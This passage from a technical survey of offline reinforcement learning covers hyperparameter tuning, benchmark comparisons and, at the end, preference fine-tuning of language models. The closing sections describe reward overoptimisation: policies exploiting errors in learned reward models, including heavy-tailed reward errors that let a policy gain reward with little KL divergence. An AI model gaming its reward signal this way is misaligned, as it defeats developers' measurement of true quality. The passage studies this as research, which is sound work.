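FQE still evaluates the Q-function at the policy's own actions. In the three-action example, it would rate a policy that always takes C at 0.80, the same as the original critic. FQE also has its own settings. Paine and colleagues used default values, checked only the number of training steps, and left tuning the rest as an open problem. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (Miyaguchi, 2022) argues that depending on these settings undermines FQE's usefulness in practice. It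 derives four methods for choosing them, which differ in computing time and in how much distribution mismatch they tolerate. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) aims only to rank the candidate policies, because a user may be able to test more than one.

Researchers still use Paine and colleagues' procedure. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on learning when to hold buses at stops, first chose its settings by running policies in a simulator. It then tested the procedure as a safer alternative, using the average value from the training critic. That source of estimates is simpler, but it was less accurate in the 2020 experiments.

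### Warning signs in CQL's training curves

Kumar, Singh and colleagues avoid estimating returns. Their workflow looks for signs in CQL's training curves that a setting is wrong.

The CQL loss raises the average Q-value of the recorded actions, so this average should increase and then level off. If it rises and later falls, the network has pushed the values of other actions so low that the recorded ones fall too. The policy then copies the data, and its performance suffers. The workflow's remedy is to use the policy from around the peak and make the network less flexible. The opposite problem is a Bellman error or CQL penalty that stays high, which calls for a more expressive network. On a simulated task with a horizon of 30 steps, Bellman errors between 1 and 2 implied errors of 30 to 60 in the Q-values, although the values of any two policies could differ by at most 30.

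In this workflow, the user changes α only if these steps fail. If the average Q-value still falls after the network becomes less flexible, α is too large. If a bigger network doesn't reduce the CQL penalty, α is too small, and the user increases it until the penalty is negative. In the three-action example with μ always on C, A overtakes C at α = 0.001 and the penalty becomes negative once α passes 0.00102, so the rule gives almost exactly the right α. The rule applies to the version of the penalty that averages over sampled actions. With a finite set of actions, the log-sum-exp version is never negative, because the log-sum-exp can't be below the average over the data.

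The researchers tested the workflow on real robots. With 100 recorded attempts per task, standard CQL failed in all 12 trials at putting a lid on a pot and in all 12 at opening a drawer. The curves suggested that the network was too small. With nine convolutional layers instead of three, the policy succeeded in 9 of the lid trials and 8 of the drawer trials. On a third task, picking up and placing an object, the policy from just after the peak succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, while later versions succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. These last differences could be partly chance, but the lid and drawer improvements are too large to be chance.

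All these experiments kept α at 1.0, a default from earlier work. This is some evidence that CQL doesn't need a new α for each task. But every task gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the experiments didn't test whether α needs to change with the reward scale. Kumar and colleagues expect α to need tuning when the data are very diverse or come from a narrow expert policy.

### How many policies a user can test

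Many users can test a few candidate policies. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) examined how the comparison between algorithms changes with the number of policies the user can test. They used another group's published results from a search over each algorithm's settings to calculate the expected return of the best of B randomly drawn policies. The table gives some of their results for Hopper.

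| Algorithm | Settings tried | B = 1 | B = 3 | All tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,507 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,742 | 2,062 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,668 |
| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 24 | 78 |

Behaviour cloning is the better choice for a user who can test no more than four policies. It has few settings that matter, so a random choice of settings is likely to be acceptable. A paper that reported only the last column would not show this advantage, because CQL is well ahead there.

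The gap between a method's best and average settings in the table is a rough measure of its sensitivity to tuning. For CQL, the best setting was 60 per cent better than the average. The gap was 56 to 70 per cent for PLAS and BCQ, which restrict the policy to actions generated by a model of the data, and for CRR, which reweights the recorded actions. Keeping the policy close to the data therefore did not make the results less dependent on tuning. MOPO, which penalises model uncertainty, gained sevenfold but never learned a useful policy. These figures come from a single robot, and the searches differed in size and in which settings they varied.

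Kurenkov and Kolesnikov ran their own experiments with hyperparameter searches of the same size for CQL, TD3+BC and behaviour cloning. The tasks were managing energy use in buildings, trading stocks and controlling an industrial process. Behaviour cloning was again competitive when the user could test only a few policies.

Their calculation assumes that testing a policy gives its true average return. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*. They argue that many published scores depend on extensive, undocumented online tuning, and that using different ranges of settings for different tasks amounts to proposing a different method for each task. They define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each setting that stays the same across all datasets.

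Their protocol has two stages:

1. Sample settings from the fixed range, train 20 policies, run each for many episodes and store the returns.
2. Draw 8 of the 20 policies and simulate a user who tests them one episode at a time. A bandit algorithm picks the policy with the highest upper confidence bound, and each test returns one stored episode. After every test, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.

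Jackson and colleagues repeat the second stage 500 times and plot performance against the number of test episodes, so a reader can see what a method achieves after 5 episodes or 100. Because each episode is noisy, a mediocre policy can look like the best one early on. They also built Unifloral, a single algorithm whose settings include the main components of earlier methods, so that researchers can compare them in shared code.

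*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the same kind of bandit with TOReL, a tuning method that needs no interaction. Both were used to tune ReBRAC, an anchored method that builds on TD3+BC. ReBRAC's returns varied widely between settings, and the bandit needed many interactions to find good settings reliably. On Walker2d, the bandit did not match TOReL within the budget tested. TOReL's developers ran this comparison, but it is direct evidence that an anchored method can need many interactions to tune online.

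### How sharply results depend on the anchor's weight

Im and colleagues measured this dependence by varying the weight of a squared-distance anchor from 0.01 to 300 on three simulated manipulation tasks. The anchored method's success rate peaked sharply at a particular weight. With too little weight, the policy chose actions outside the data, and with too much, it copied the actions in the data. They report that the best weight depends on the scale of the rewards, the diversity of the data and the capacity of the model.

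Their own method, latent policy steering (LPS), chooses the input noise of a generative model instead of penalising distance. Its success rate hardly changed over the same range. But LPS has no anchor weight, so Im and colleagues applied the weight to the loss that trains the generative model. The comparison therefore shows that LPS is less sensitive to this weight than the distance-penalising method is to its anchor weight, but not that LPS handles the same trade-off better. DSRL, another method that steers a generative model through its noise, was also insensitive to the weight but performed worse than LPS throughout.

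Removing the weight has other drawbacks. LPS can't recover a type of good behaviour that the generative model has failed to learn, and Im and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the noise to a sphere may prevent LPS from moving far beyond the demonstrations. Success rates also fell considerably when Im and colleagues replaced the sphere with ordinary or truncated Gaussian noise.

### Whether an anchor removes manual tuning

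Chen and Zhang claim that KL regularisation recovers equilibria in games "without the overhead of tuning confidence-based bonuses". This is true of their algorithm, but the user still has to supply η. For five players, raising η from 1 to 2 multiplies the exponential factor in their error bound by about 148.

If the user values staying near the reference policy for its own sake, η reflects how much they value it and needs no tuning. If the user only wants reward, η has to suit the data. It should be larger when the data are plentiful or the behaviour policy is poor, and smaller when a few records with high rewards by chance could mislead the learner. The sharp peak that Im and colleagues found, and the gains from tuning in the Hopper results, suggest that the choice matters a great deal in practice. This evidence is indirect because none of those experiments used an explicit KL penalty.

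An anchor has some advantages. The user can choose its behaviour model with held-out data, and Paine and colleagues' results suggest that policies near the data are easier to rank. In one-step problems, η can also be read directly as a limit on how much more likely any action can become. A confidence penalty has the advantage of shrinking automatically as records accumulate, and its multiplier usually doesn't depend on the reward scale. On the present evidence, replacing a confidence penalty with an anchor saves the work of estimating uncertainty, but the user still has to tune the anchor's strength.

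### Setting conservatism automatically or after training

Some methods try to make the choice less critical. Adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC) treats pessimism as a game between a policy and a critic. In a one-step problem, the critic responds to each policy π with the value function f that minimises

E_π[f] − E_π_b[f] + β · E_D[(f − r)²].

The critic f minimises the estimated value of π relative to the behaviour policy π_b while still fitting the data, and β sets how closely it must fit. The actor then picks the policy with the largest E_π[f] − E_π_b[f]. Copying π_b always scores zero, so for any β, the chosen policy's estimated value is at least as high as that of π_b, even under this pessimistic critic.

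With limited data, β still matters. In a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

f(a) = r̂(a) − (1/(2β)) · ( π(a)/π_b(a) − 1 ),

where r̂(a) is the observed mean. This is the CQL formula with α = 1/(2β). In the three-action example with β = 500, the actor takes C half the time and earns 0.45, less than the behaviour policy's 0.594. The critic could only have prevented this by departing further from C's five misleading records, and a large β makes that costly. With more data, the records would mislead less and a wider range of β would be safe.

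Confidence-conditioned value functions make it possible to choose how cautious to be after training. The network takes a confidence level as an extra input and learns a lower bound for each level, so one training run produces policies ranging from nearly greedy to very cautious. Suppose each action in the three-action example gets its own one-sided penalty, √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where 1 − δ is the confidence level. The learner then takes A at any level above 37 per cent and C at any level below it. Once deployed, it can adjust the level in response to the rewards it receives. Without that feedback, the user has to choose the level in advance. In large problems, the network also needs a substitute for the counts N.

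It may be impossible to determine the right amount of pessimism from the offline data alone. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with different balances between predicted reward and model uncertainty, then fine-tuned them online. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the data, while the most optimistic did best when the rewards and dynamics had changed. The paper reports the same reversal in four controlled settings with different tasks and data quality. No offline selection method could choose correctly between these policies without knowing which task the policy would face.

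The paper's own method, HiP3, trains a pool of policies with different balances between pessimism and optimism. During deployment, a bandit algorithm chooses a policy from a subset of the pool according to the current state, and the chosen policy continues to learn. This replaces a search over the penalty weight λ, in which each candidate value needs its own training and fine-tuning. But HiP3 needs online rewards, and its optimistic policies act in the real system while the bandit is still learning how good they are. The user also has to choose the pool size, the scale for measuring uncertainty and how much the bandit explores.

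When the user already has several trained policies, the interaction budget has to cover both evaluation and fine-tuning. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a budget of 160,000 steps. Each round of its method uses 10,000 steps for fine-tuning and 10,000 for evaluation, so the budget lasts eight rounds. The paper compares this method with using the whole budget for evaluation and with fine-tuning only the policy that an offline estimate ranks first. Evaluation alone gave reliable scores at this budget, but it can't produce a policy better than the best one in the initial set, and it could do worse with more candidates or fewer steps.

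*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a limit on how closely any such procedure can match a user who knows in advance which policy will end up best after fine-tuning. The lower bound on the shortfall depends on the number of candidates and the budget. In the problem used in the proof, every way of choosing does as well on average as fine-tuning the first candidate throughout.

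## Results on offline control benchmarks

Researchers compare offline methods mainly on simulated robots, where they can run a trained policy and measure its true return. Most of the evidence comes from two public collections of tasks and datasets, D4RL and OGBench. D4RL is older and has results for all the main methods from a single set of implementations. Papers from 2025 and 2026 rely more on OGBench, which is harder, but their comparisons often leave out conservative Q-learning (CQL) and the ensemble methods.

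### What D4RL and OGBench contain

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, assembled datasets that differ mainly in who or what produced them. Four groups of tasks appear in most comparisons:

- Gym-MuJoCo has three running robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The data come from a random policy, a half-trained policy (medium), everything recorded while training to that level (medium replay), or equal parts of medium and expert data.
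- Maze2D asks a ball to reach a fixed goal. The records show it travelling between other points, so the learner has to join pieces of different routes.
- AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot and gives a reward only at the goal.
- Adroit has a 24-joint robot hand that hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. The data are 25 human demonstrations per task, a large set from an expert policy, or a half-and-half mixture of demonstrations and attempts to imitate them (cloned).

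D4RL normalises each return as

score = 100 · (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A policy that acts at random scores 0, but the meaning of 100 varies by task. For the running robots, it is the return of a soft actor-critic agent. In Maze2D, it is the return of the hand-written controller that collected the data, and a good learner can more than double it. In AntMaze, it is an estimate of the highest possible score, so results are percentages of successful episodes. An average over all the tasks mixes these scales. Fu and colleagues note that D4RL does not cover random environments in depth, so its scores are limited evidence of how well methods handle the random transitions that complicate the theory.

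*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 85 datasets for eight types of environment. Its longest maze task takes about 3,000 steps, compared with about 400 in D4RL's AntMaze. Some datasets contain only short trips, and the learner must join up to eight of them. Others contain only noisy wandering. The manipulation data come from a scripted robot arm that moves blocks or presses buttons at random.

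The original OGBench has no rewards, and the learner must reach whatever goal state it receives. The benchmark also has 410 single-task versions for ordinary offline learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) explains that each version fixes one goal and relabels the data with a semi-sparse reward for that goal. The usual score is the percentage of episodes that reach the goal.

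### One set of implementations

*CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022) reimplements ten offline methods in single files and runs them on the same 30 D4RL datasets, with four random seeds each. It keeps the settings from the original papers where possible. The table gives average scores for the policy at the end of training, with behaviour cloning as the baseline.

| Method | Gym-MuJoCo | Maze2D | AntMaze | Adroit |
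|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 50 | 1 | 17 | 48 |
| TD3+BC | 76 | 62 | 19 | 10 |
| AWAC | 79 | 122 | 19 | 56 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 82 | 46 | 57 | 53 |
| ReBRAC | 90 | 97 | 78 | 59 |
| CQL | 78 | 34 | 51 | 2 |
| SAC-N | 84 | 141 | 0 | 12 |
| EDAC | 93 | 83 | 0 | 19 |

The first five methods copy the data or keep the policy close to the data, and the last three lower the Q-values. ReBRAC is the only method that does well in every group, but several of its creators also developed CORL. EDAC, an ensemble method, performs best on the running robots but never reaches the goal in AntMaze.

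Scores differ as much within each family of methods as between families. TD3+BC and ReBRAC both penalise squared distance from the recorded actions, yet their AntMaze scores are 59 points apart. CQL and EDAC both act on the Q-values, and their AntMaze scores are 51 points apart.

Some of these scores depend more on the implementation than on the method. CQL averages 2 on Adroit in CORL, but *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced ReBRAC, quotes an average of 40 from another group's runs. It also reports 50 for a tuned TD3+BC, against 10 in CORL. Tarasov and colleagues call CQL "extremely sensitive" to settings and implementation details, and found that settings from one software framework sometimes failed in another. The Adroit column is therefore poor evidence against conservative penalties.

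The choice of checkpoint matters too. On Hopper's medium dataset, SAC-N scores 41 at the end of training but 102 at its best point.

### Which data favour which method

CORL's scores show a clearer pattern when regrouped by type of data. The first three rows show averages over the three running robots, the fourth over the four Adroit tasks with expert data, and the last over the two largest mazes.

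| Data | Cloning | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 53 | 64 | 66 | 84 | 62 | 65 | 88 |
| Medium replay | 29 | 65 | 75 | 77 | 71 | 80 | 83 |
| Medium and expert | 69 | 101 | 105 | 108 | 101 | 105 | 108 |
| Adroit, expert | 112 | 31 | 117 | 125 | 0 | 28 | 51 |
| AntMaze, large | 0 | 0 | 36 | 58 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

The ensembles do best on medium replay, the most mixed of these datasets, which is consistent with the theory of uncertainty penalties. But EDAC and ReBRAC are only six points apart, and the ensembles require a lot of computation. On Hopper, SAC-N used up to 500 networks and EDAC up to 50. When the running data include expert behaviour, every method except cloning scores above 100, so the choice among the other methods makes little difference.

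Methods that stay close to the data do better on narrow expert datasets. On Adroit's expert datasets, behaviour cloning scores 112, IQL and ReBRAC score slightly higher, and EDAC scores less than half as much. The pattern is similar on the pen task with 25 human demonstrations, where cloning scores 71, ReBRAC 103 and EDAC 5. On the other three tasks, every method scores close to zero with human data.

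The ReBRAC paper reports results for random data, which CORL does not. Across the three running robots, TD3+BC, IQL and CQL all average about 14, and ReBRAC averages 19. SAC-RND has the highest average, 22. It penalises unfamiliar actions in both the actor and the critic, and measures familiarity by how well a network trained on the data predicts the output of a fixed random network. All the methods score low on these datasets, and SAC-RND's scores on Hopper varied widely between seeds.

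Results on random and expert data differ more sharply when agents learn from camera images. The same paper tests ReBRAC on V-D4RL, an image-based counterpart of D4RL. On random and mixed data for a walking and a running robot, Offline DV2, a pessimistic model-based method, scored highest on all four datasets, with scores between 29 and 62. ReBRAC scored between 13 and 47. On expert data, Offline DV2 scored only 5 and 11, while cloning scored 92 and 67. CQL scored nearly as high as cloning, with 90 and 62, so lowering Q-values does not by itself prevent a learner from following an expert.

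The methods differ most on navigation tasks with sparse rewards. In the large mazes, IQL, CQL and ReBRAC reach the goal at least some of the time, while TD3+BC and CORL's two ensembles never do. However, according to the ReBRAC paper, MSG, an ensemble method that trains each network on its own targets, achieved the best AntMaze results of its time with 64 networks.

The ranking of algorithms on AntMaze changes when training continues online. In CORL's tests, CQL's score rose from 48 to 96, while ReBRAC's stayed at about 79. Cal-QL, the variant of CQL that stops lowering value estimates once they reach the behaviour policy's value, rose from 53 to 97. Its final lead over CQL was less than two points, much smaller than Nakamoto and colleagues had reported across their 11 tasks. On Adroit's cloned data, ReBRAC rose from 20 to 93, while CQL and Cal-QL stayed near zero.

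### How much of ReBRAC's gain comes from the penalty

ReBRAC keeps TD3+BC's squared-distance penalty on the actor and also applies such a penalty, with a separate weight, to the critic's target. It gives the actor and critic networks three hidden layers each instead of two. The critic also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size and, in earlier studies, helped to prevent extreme Q-values away from the data. Training uses larger batches for the running robots, and in AntMaze it uses a discount factor γ of 0.999 instead of 0.99.

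The change in γ matters because AntMaze gives its only reward at the end. A reward of 1 received after 400 steps is worth about 0.02 at the start if γ is 0.99, and about 0.67 if γ is 0.999. Errors in the Q-network can easily hide the smaller value.

The developers removed one change at a time and ran the result on all three groups of tasks.

| Version | Gym-MuJoCo | AntMaze | Adroit | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
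| TD3+BC, tuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| Without the critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| Without the actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| Without layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| Without the extra layers | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

The actor's penalty is essential, but TD3+BC already had it. The critic penalty is the only new regularisation towards the data, and it adds 0.7 points, so most of the 14-point gap between tuned TD3+BC and ReBRAC must come from the network and training changes. In AntMaze these changes depend on one another. Removing layer normalisation from ReBRAC cuts its score from 75 to 0, removing the extra layers cuts it to 18, and restoring the old γ cuts it to 21. TD3+BC with only γ changed scores 17.5.

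In the CORL experiments, Tarasov and colleagues had to give CQL's critic five hidden layers to make the algorithm work in AntMaze, whereas standard TD3+BC has two. CQL's 31-point lead over TD3+BC therefore reflects both a different penalty and a deeper network. In the ReBRAC experiments, adding only the extra layers gave TD3+BC a score of 44 in AntMaze, not far below CQL's 51 in CORL.

The ReBRAC paper also cites Fujimoto and Gu's finding that CQL performs poorly without the implementation changes introduced alongside it. The experiments did not apply the full set of ReBRAC's changes to CQL, IQL or the ensembles, and the paper leaves that test to future work. Such changes may not transfer to other algorithms, since larger batches helped ReBRAC on the locomotion tasks but reduced TD3+BC's average score there to 14.

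### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, D4RL no longer separated good methods well. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) calls the standard D4RL tasks saturated but still uses the harder AntMaze and Adroit tasks. Its method, flow Q-learning (FQL), keeps a one-step policy close to a flow model of the data. The paper tests FQL on 73 tasks from OGBench and D4RL and reports the best or nearly the best result on most of them. It describes ReBRAC as the most similar method to FQL among those with simpler policies, because both are behaviour-regularised actor-critics.

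Several later methods have beaten FQL. On six OGBench tasks, including mazes and manipulation, the one-step method in *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* averaged 68, compared with 63 for SORL-8, another flow-based method, and 47 for FQL. Im and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on OGBench with latent policy steering, which restricts actions to the outputs of a generative model of the data. They observe that most leading offline methods follow the pattern of TD3+BC but use more expressive models of behaviour.

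Other gains come from the critic. *floq* (2025) uses a policy like FQL's but computes each Q-value through a series of small flow steps instead of one pass through a network. On OGBench's default tasks, it more than doubled the performance of DSRL, another steering method. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its own flow-based critic is competitive and sometimes helpful but not uniformly better than existing methods.

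An approach closer to the KL theory comes from Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They maximise the log-probability of the policy's actions under a model π_b of the behaviour policy, minus λ times the KL divergence from a distribution proportional to exp(Q). The solution is

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)) · π_b(a)^(1/λ).

Their main experiments set λ = 1, which gives the KL-anchored optimum with the behaviour policy as reference and η = 1. With this setting throughout, the method roughly matched ReBRAC, which was tuned separately for each dataset, on most of D4RL's locomotion datasets. It did worse than ReBRAC on HalfCheetah's medium data and better on two Walker2d datasets, and its performance declined less as the mazes grew. The critic still uses the lower of two Q-estimates, so these experiments don't test KL anchoring without pessimism.

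Most of the leading recent methods constrain the policy, usually with a distance or a generative model instead of an explicit KL term. Their results do not show that explicit pessimism is worse on the newer OGBench tasks. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares its method with CQL and TD3+BC on D4RL, but its only baselines with simple policies on OGBench are behavioural cloning, IQL and ReBRAC. *Flow Q-Learning* uses the same three simple-policy baselines on OGBench.

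The work of Jackson and colleagues is a partial exception to the trend. They searched for good combinations of components within their unified algorithm and report that two combinations, the model-free TD3-AWR and the model-based MoBRAC, substantially outperform established baselines.

### Whether overestimation is the main obstacle

Geng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Offline RL Needs Going Beyond Pessimism*, question the assumption behind all these comparisons that methods differ mainly in how they handle overestimated actions. They note that conservative methods address overestimation directly but remain unstable in practice. In their experiments, regularising the Q-network's representation (the features it computes from a state and an action before assigning a value) accounted for a large part of the improvement in modern offline methods. Changing only how a conservative algorithm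 handles its representation also improved results on several problems.

A well-chosen penalty can still fail if the network's features do not separate good actions from bad ones. Consistent with this, ReBRAC's score fell by almost half without layer normalisation, even though both penalties stayed in place. A difference in score between CQL and an anchored method may therefore be due to one having learned better features.

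*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) varied the amount of data to see which part of the algorithm limited performance. Often it was the objective that turns Q-values into a policy, or how well the policy generalised to the states it encountered at test time. The paper recommends improving the policy by following the gradient of the Q-function, and continuing to train the policy with the value function at test time. When users can gather more data, it recommends data with high coverage.

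Two of the goal-reaching methods that Park and colleagues tested in OGBench learn the same kind of value function, related to IQL's, but extract different policies from it. One extracts an ordinary policy, and the other extracts a two-level policy that first picks an intermediate target. In the large AntMaze, the ordinary policy succeeded 16 per cent of the time and the two-level policy 91 per cent. The ordinary policy did better at moving a single cube, with 53 per cent compared with 15.

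IQL trains its policy by weighted imitation of recorded actions, while ReBRAC follows the critic's gradient. The 21-point gap between them on AntMaze therefore cannot be attributed solely to how they treat values.

The third challenge concerns the datasets. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained offline methods with deliberately wrong rewards, such as zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward. On many benchmark datasets, the policies still performed well and behaved safely.

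The paper traces this to pessimism combined with bias in the data. Suppose every reward is zero and the learner subtracts 1 for each step outside the data. With γ at 0.99, a path that leaves the data for good incurs a total discounted penalty of up to 100, while one that stays incurs none, so the learner tries to stay. If the data contain many long, successful runs and little about what follows a fall, the learner can do this by remaining upright. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the data, a learner can find a nearly optimal and safe policy from any reward in a given class, even if the true reward is not in that class.

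A high score on such a dataset is weak evidence that a method estimated values correctly. Anchored methods get a similar benefit for a different reason. With zero rewards, the KL-anchored optimum is the reference policy, so the learner copies the data and gets the same return as the behaviour policy. A pessimistic learner may do better or worse than that, depending on which policies can stay within the data. Training each method with all rewards set to zero would show how much of its usual score depends on the rewards.

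## Fine-tuning language models on fixed preference data

Fine-tuning a language model on human preferences is usually a one-step offline problem, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. The dataset is a fixed set of comparisons between responses, and nearly all possible responses are missing from it. The standard procedure has three stages:

1. Developers train the model to imitate good example responses. The result is the reference policy, which usually also writes the responses that people compare.
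2. They fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, to the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. They train the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise the score minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that without the KL penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. The reward model usually gives its score at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at every token (a word or part of a word).

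Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the last two stages. In the KL-anchored optimum, a response's reward equals (1/η) · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward and fits the policy directly, by maximising the average of

log σ( (1/η) · log( π(a₊)/π_ref(a₊) ) − (1/η) · log( π(a₋)/π_ref(a₋) ) ),

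where a₊ is the preferred response, a₋ is the rejected one and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

DPO is fully offline, since it uses only recorded responses. The three-stage procedure is only partly offline, because its usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), generates new responses throughout training and scores them with the reward model. Nobody labels these responses, so the reward model's errors go uncorrected. The procedure resembles MOPO, which trains a policy inside a learned model, except that here only the reward is uncertain. Results from PPO therefore show the effects of fixed reward data, but they may not apply to methods that never generate new responses.

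### Reward overoptimisation

Reward overoptimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of the responses falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human labels, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to these labels, trained policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

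The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more.

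Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall, so the errors must have some other structure. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy score but never decline.

In most of these runs the KL penalty was zero. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, as early stopping would have. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings, and PPO already limits how far the policy moves in each update. If the result holds generally, a KL penalty helps only when the user picks a good stopping distance, which can't be determined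 from the proxy score.

DPO and related methods also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how their win rates, judged by GPT-4, change with distance from the reference. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

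### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The theorems in earlier sections mostly assume bounded rewards, which limits how much a single error can matter. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine unbounded rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and ask whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

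Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as close to zero as you like. Suppose one reference response in a million has a learned reward above 1,000, and these responses average 2,000. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time gains about 20 in average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If one reference response in a trillion has a reward above a million, and these average two million, a policy that produces them once in 100,000 responses also gains about 20, with a divergence of only 0.00015. If the extreme rewards are errors, the responses are no better than the reference's.

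This doesn't work with an exponential tail. A policy that gains 10 by producing extreme responses has a divergence of about 10, however rare and extreme those responses are. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

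They also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On 16,000 responses written by a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Producing the highest-reward sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13, so it was a poor way to exploit the reward. They found no sign that these models had the dangerous kind of error, though such a search can miss extreme cases. Bounding the reward would rule out this error.

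### A problem where KL regularisation fails

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL regularisation can fail even with bounded rewards. They judge a learner by whether it can match any policy that the data cover well, measured on reward without the KL penalty. Pessimistic methods can do this.

Their example has one prompt and four responses, and the learner has n comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy.

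| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare 1 | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare 2 | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Other | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The learner is given that one of the last two columns is correct. There is about a 13 per cent chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both columns then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. It can't identify the best response in this case, but it could still choose the safe one, which makes up half the data.

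With n = 1,000, the KL-anchored policy for the wrong column gives the safe response 94 per cent of the time at η = 7, half the time at η = 13.8, and 4 per cent of the time at η = 20. The even split occurs at η = 2 · ln n, where the exponential weight on Rare 2 offsets its low reference probability. Above that value, the policy loses at least about a quarter of a point relative to the safe response.

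A moderate η solves this problem, so Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, where the safe response is only slightly better than the others and a policy with a small η gives it too little probability. With n comparisons, an η above 2 · ln n fails on the first prompt, while a smaller η loses reward on the second. If the two prompts are equally common and the reward gap on the second is chosen to make the loss largest for each n, the average loss with a smaller η is at least about 0.010 for 1,000 comparisons and 0.005 for a million. Halving this minimum loss requires squaring the number of comparisons.

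These losses are small, and the rare responses become rarer as the dataset grows, as they do in Liu's example for the plug-in estimator. Still, no setting of η gives the guarantee that pessimism does. Adding an imitation term to DPO's loss, which other researchers had proposed as a form of pessimism, fails on the same problem. The existing proofs for that method require a convex class of reward functions, which neural networks don't form.

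The result is consistent with Wu and colleagues' theorem that greedy estimation from preferences is efficient. The theorem concerns reward minus the KL penalty, and its bound contains the factor exp(2η + 1), which is about 10¹² at η = 13.8.

### Why chi-squared penalises large ratios more

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, a divergence that conservative Q-learning implicitly penalises in the tabular setting. The difference between the KL and chi-squared penalties is easiest to see when there are two actions and the learned policy swaps the probabilities that the behaviour policy gives them.

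| Behaviour policy | Learned policy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.76 | 7.11 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 4.50 | 97 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.001, 0.999 | 6.89 | 997 |

KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π_b(a), while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. From the top row to the bottom row, the second action's ratio rises from 9 to 999, but its logarithm rises only from 2.2 to 6.9.

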